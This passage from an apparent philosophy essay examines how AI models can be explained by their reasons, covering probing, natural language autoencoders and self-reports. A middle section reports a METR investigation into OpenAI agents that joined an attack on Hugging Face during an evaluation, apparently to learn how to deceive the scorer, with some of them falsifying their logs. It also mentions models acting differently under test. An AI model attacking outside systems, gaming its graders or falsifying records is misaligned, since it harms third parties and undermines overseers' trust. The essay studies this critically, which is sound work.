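Other researchers test how a model uses its states. In one experiment, they edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit had done more than replace one word with another. But the model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which a person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily do. The explanation "it believes the tower is in Rome" therefore predicts only some of the model's behaviour.

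### Believing and merely accepting

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that findings about a model's internal states can show what attitudes it has unless researchers also study its behaviour in many contexts. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action whether or not one believes it.

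A barrister, for instance, might accept in court that her client is innocent. She reasons from this and keeps her other claims consistent with it, just as she would if she believed it. But outside court she might not trust him with her belongings. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts can change with what is at stake. A probe that found "he is innocent" in the barrister's brain during the trial wouldn't show whether she believed it or only accepted it.

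The difference between believing something and only accepting it matters for reason explanations because the two attitudes lead to different predictions. Suppose a model gives frank medical advice, and researchers find an internal state representing the user as a doctor. If the model believes the user is a doctor, it should also use that information when the user later asks about hospital jobs. If it has only accepted this for a role-play, it might drop it as soon as someone's health seems to be at risk.

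Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. For a language model, that means varying, for example, the wording of the request, the earlier conversation and the tools available. They mention experiments by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then checked whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had read about an issue or debated it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without claiming that the models believe anything.

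Friedman and Duede are right that internal evidence leaves rival explanations open, but so does behavioural evidence. Researchers have varied chimpanzees' circumstances in many ingenious ways without settling whether chimpanzees evaluate evidence. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. With a model, unlike a chimpanzee, researchers can also alter the internal state. It makes sense to do this first, to find out whether the state affects the answer, and then to vary the context, to find out what sort of attitude the state is. Friedman and Duede could accept this approach, since they object to relying mainly on internal methods, not to using them.

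### Descriptions that identify a state

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's internal states in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in 2026 for Anthropic's models. They trained two copies of a model together: one writes a short description of an internal state, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second reconstruct the state accurately. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the internal states.

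Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough for reconstructing a state but false about what the state does. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about "sorry" and "unfortunately" might be all that the second copy needs to reconstruct the state. The reconstruction might then be just as accurate if we deleted the part about bad news, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. They compare the description to that of a witness who enables the police to pick out a suspect but can't tell them what the suspect did that night.

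False claims might make reconstruction harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested something like this by deleting individual claims from the descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the results were noisy. All of these claims were about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it. The descriptions also kept including invented details at about the same rate throughout training.

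The developers rely on more than reconstruction. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into internal states, and used the difference between them to alter the model's own state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This evidence about what the state does comes from changing the state, not from the quality of the description.

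In another experiment, they changed a description to say that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded, and the model's choices changed too. The developers took this as evidence of what the model had believed. Šekrst and Geld answer that the state could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a disposition towards certain outputs, since each would respond to the change in the same way. Distinguishing the barrister's belief from her acceptance poses a similar problem, and a severe test might help here too. The researchers could ask the model to get the *lowest* reward it can. A model that represents even numbers as penalised should now choose them, while one that is merely disposed to avoid even numbers should keep avoiding them.

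Šekrst and Geld also argue that independent checks are unavailable where we most need them, such as when a model may have a hidden aim, because nobody knows the truth to compare the description with. This seems too pessimistic. Nobody has an independent record of why a gazelle runs either, but we can still test what different explanations predict. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing a description's claim about a state's role, altering the model to match, and seeing what the model does. But a model with a hidden aim may also behave deceptively during the test, so a single successful prediction may be only weak evidence.

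### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out computer security tasks when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, although stealing the answers might seem the more natural motive (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

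Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had worked out what they were supposed to hand in, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained in a forbidden way. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained their answers. The agents' reason was therefore mistaken, like Anna's when she takes her umbrella because a neighbour is hosing down his car.

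The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. A chain of thought may not report what produced an agent's behaviour. The messages are better evidence in one respect, because the agents used them to divide up the work. If one agent asks others to find out about the scorer and they start doing so, the request is part of what happened, not just a later account of it. Many agents were also already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

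The evidence is weakest on how the agents would have behaved in different circumstances. METR couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. If the model had been available, an experimenter might have told some of the agents that the scorer looked only at the final answer. Those agents should then have lost interest in Hugging Face if METR is right about their motive, but carried on if they were only joining in with the others.

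METR describes several other sources of uncertainty. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The same model had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but they may have missed subtler ones. The investigators therefore say only that this motive *seemed* to be the main one.

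An individual agent's reason for joining may also have differed from the group's aim. METR reports that agents joined because they thought research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they acted on one another's requests. This is compatible with the explanation that they wanted to help. A child may give a friend half her sandwich partly because her parents taught her to share, but her reason may be that the friend is hungry.

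### Does talk of reasons treat models as persons?

Saying that the agents wanted to help their peers may lead people to imagine loyal friends who might later regret what they did. Critics can object that describing only the computations would be safer. Šekrst and Geld illustrate the danger with press reports that natural language autoencoders reveal what models are thinking. A regulator who believed these reports might treat a description as a model's testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating description as evidence that the model had done nothing wrong.

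Chalmers considers the related objection that AI systems have no beliefs or desires because they have no minds. He replies that we can use broader notions of representation and goals that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. He grants that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its computations alone. But people would struggle to understand such an explanation, and it would leave out why the system acted and many of the generalisations they care about.

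Explaining models' behaviour by their reasons can reveal generalisations that aren't apparent from a description of their computations. This argument is more likely to convince a critic who denies that models have reasons than the complaint that such a description leaves the reasons out, which assumes that models have them. Hundreds of agents took different steps against Hugging Face, each through its own long series of calculations. The explanation that they were trying to learn about the scorer connects these steps. It also predicts that the agents would have tried other sources of the same information and would have stopped if they had learnt that the scorer didn't check their methods. Someone who had only the calculations would need to find out what the calculations had in common before making these predictions.

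However, the thermostat shows how little may follow from this. "It turned the heating on because the room was cold" adds hardly anything to a description of the switch, and Hurley would deny that the thermostat has any reasons. SmartCredit may be similar, since it produces a score and doesn't seem to pursue anything. Saying that it marked Lucie down "because she paid late" may only be a convenient way of saying which information lowered the score. The explanation of the agents' behaviour is more informative, because they adapted what they did to what they found out.

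Even a very successful reason explanation wouldn't show that the agents felt loyalty or could feel regret, because the predictions about the scorer don't depend on either. Attributing such feelings to them would require separate evidence. When people say what an agent's reason was, they can avoid much of the confusion by also saying what they expect the agent to do in other circumstances.

### How much weight does a model's own account deserve?

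When asked for their reasons, models often fail to mention considerations that changed their answers. Šekrst and Geld point out that people have a similar problem. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had a record of the original choices.

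Some of what people say about themselves is still informative. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting what one attended to during a task from explaining why one reached a decision, which takes further inference. Šekrst and Geld similarly contrast "cilantro tastes like soap to me" with the further claim that this is why the speaker left the restaurant early. We normally believe the claim about taste because people are usually right about how things taste to them, but they are much less reliable about what caused their behaviour.

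A model's explanations of its own behaviour need a comparable record before we can rely on them, and they may have one for some kinds of claim but not others. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their internal states, but this doesn't show that they can reliably explain why they recommended a particular treatment. More relevant evidence would be how often the same model's explanations of similar recommendations had passed tests in which researchers changed the supposed reason. Without such a record, the model's explanation is a hypothesis, though often a useful one because it suggests what to test.

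How much checking is needed also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the bank's chatbot tells Lucie that her low income was the problem, she can use this as a hint about what to ask next. But before the bank gives the same reason in a refusal letter, it should run her file again with a higher income and see whether the score changes.

### Who has to answer for what a model does?

Holding someone answerable means demanding that she justify what she did, and perhaps blaming her if she can't. Having a reason isn't enough to make this appropriate. If a dog steals a roast chicken because it is hungry, Glock would say that it acts for a reason. We might train the dog or shut the kitchen door, but asking it for a justification would be pointless, because it can't consider whether its hunger was a good enough reason.

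The same seems to apply to any system that has reasons but can't evaluate them. Parents do hold small children to account before the children are much good at evaluating reasons, partly because this is how children learn, though the parents still have to answer for much of what a child does in the meantime. Friedman and Duede discuss a similar idea called *mindshaping*, on which attributing beliefs and aims to others helps to make their behaviour more predictable and cooperative. Treating models as answerable might improve their behaviour too. That would be a good reason to do it, but it wouldn't show that models owe anyone a justification.

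The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case, because they may have evaluated some of their reasons. One gave up an attempt to manipulate the scorer after estimating that the attempt had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result. METR also reports that agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. If people did this, we would blame them more than if they hadn't realised it was wrong. But an agent might have written that the attack was unethical only because such remarks are common in the text it learnt from. We could test this by checking whether agents that judge the attack unethical are ever less willing to take part, and whether they withdraw that judgement when they learn that the computers' owner has given permission.

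Even if the agents can evaluate their reasons, it is unclear how anyone could call them to account. Many of their runs ended within days, and OpenAI then encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it is closer to restraining the model than to demanding a justification. It also prevented the investigators from testing their account of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI can still answer for having run the agents in conditions that allowed the attack.

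SmartCredit can't consider whether a taste for French film is a good reason to turn Lucie down, so a person at the bank has to. The bank can't justify the refusal just by telling her the system's reason, even if the bank has identified that reason correctly. If nobody there can find out whether her Twitter account counted against her, someone should reassess her application without using the account.
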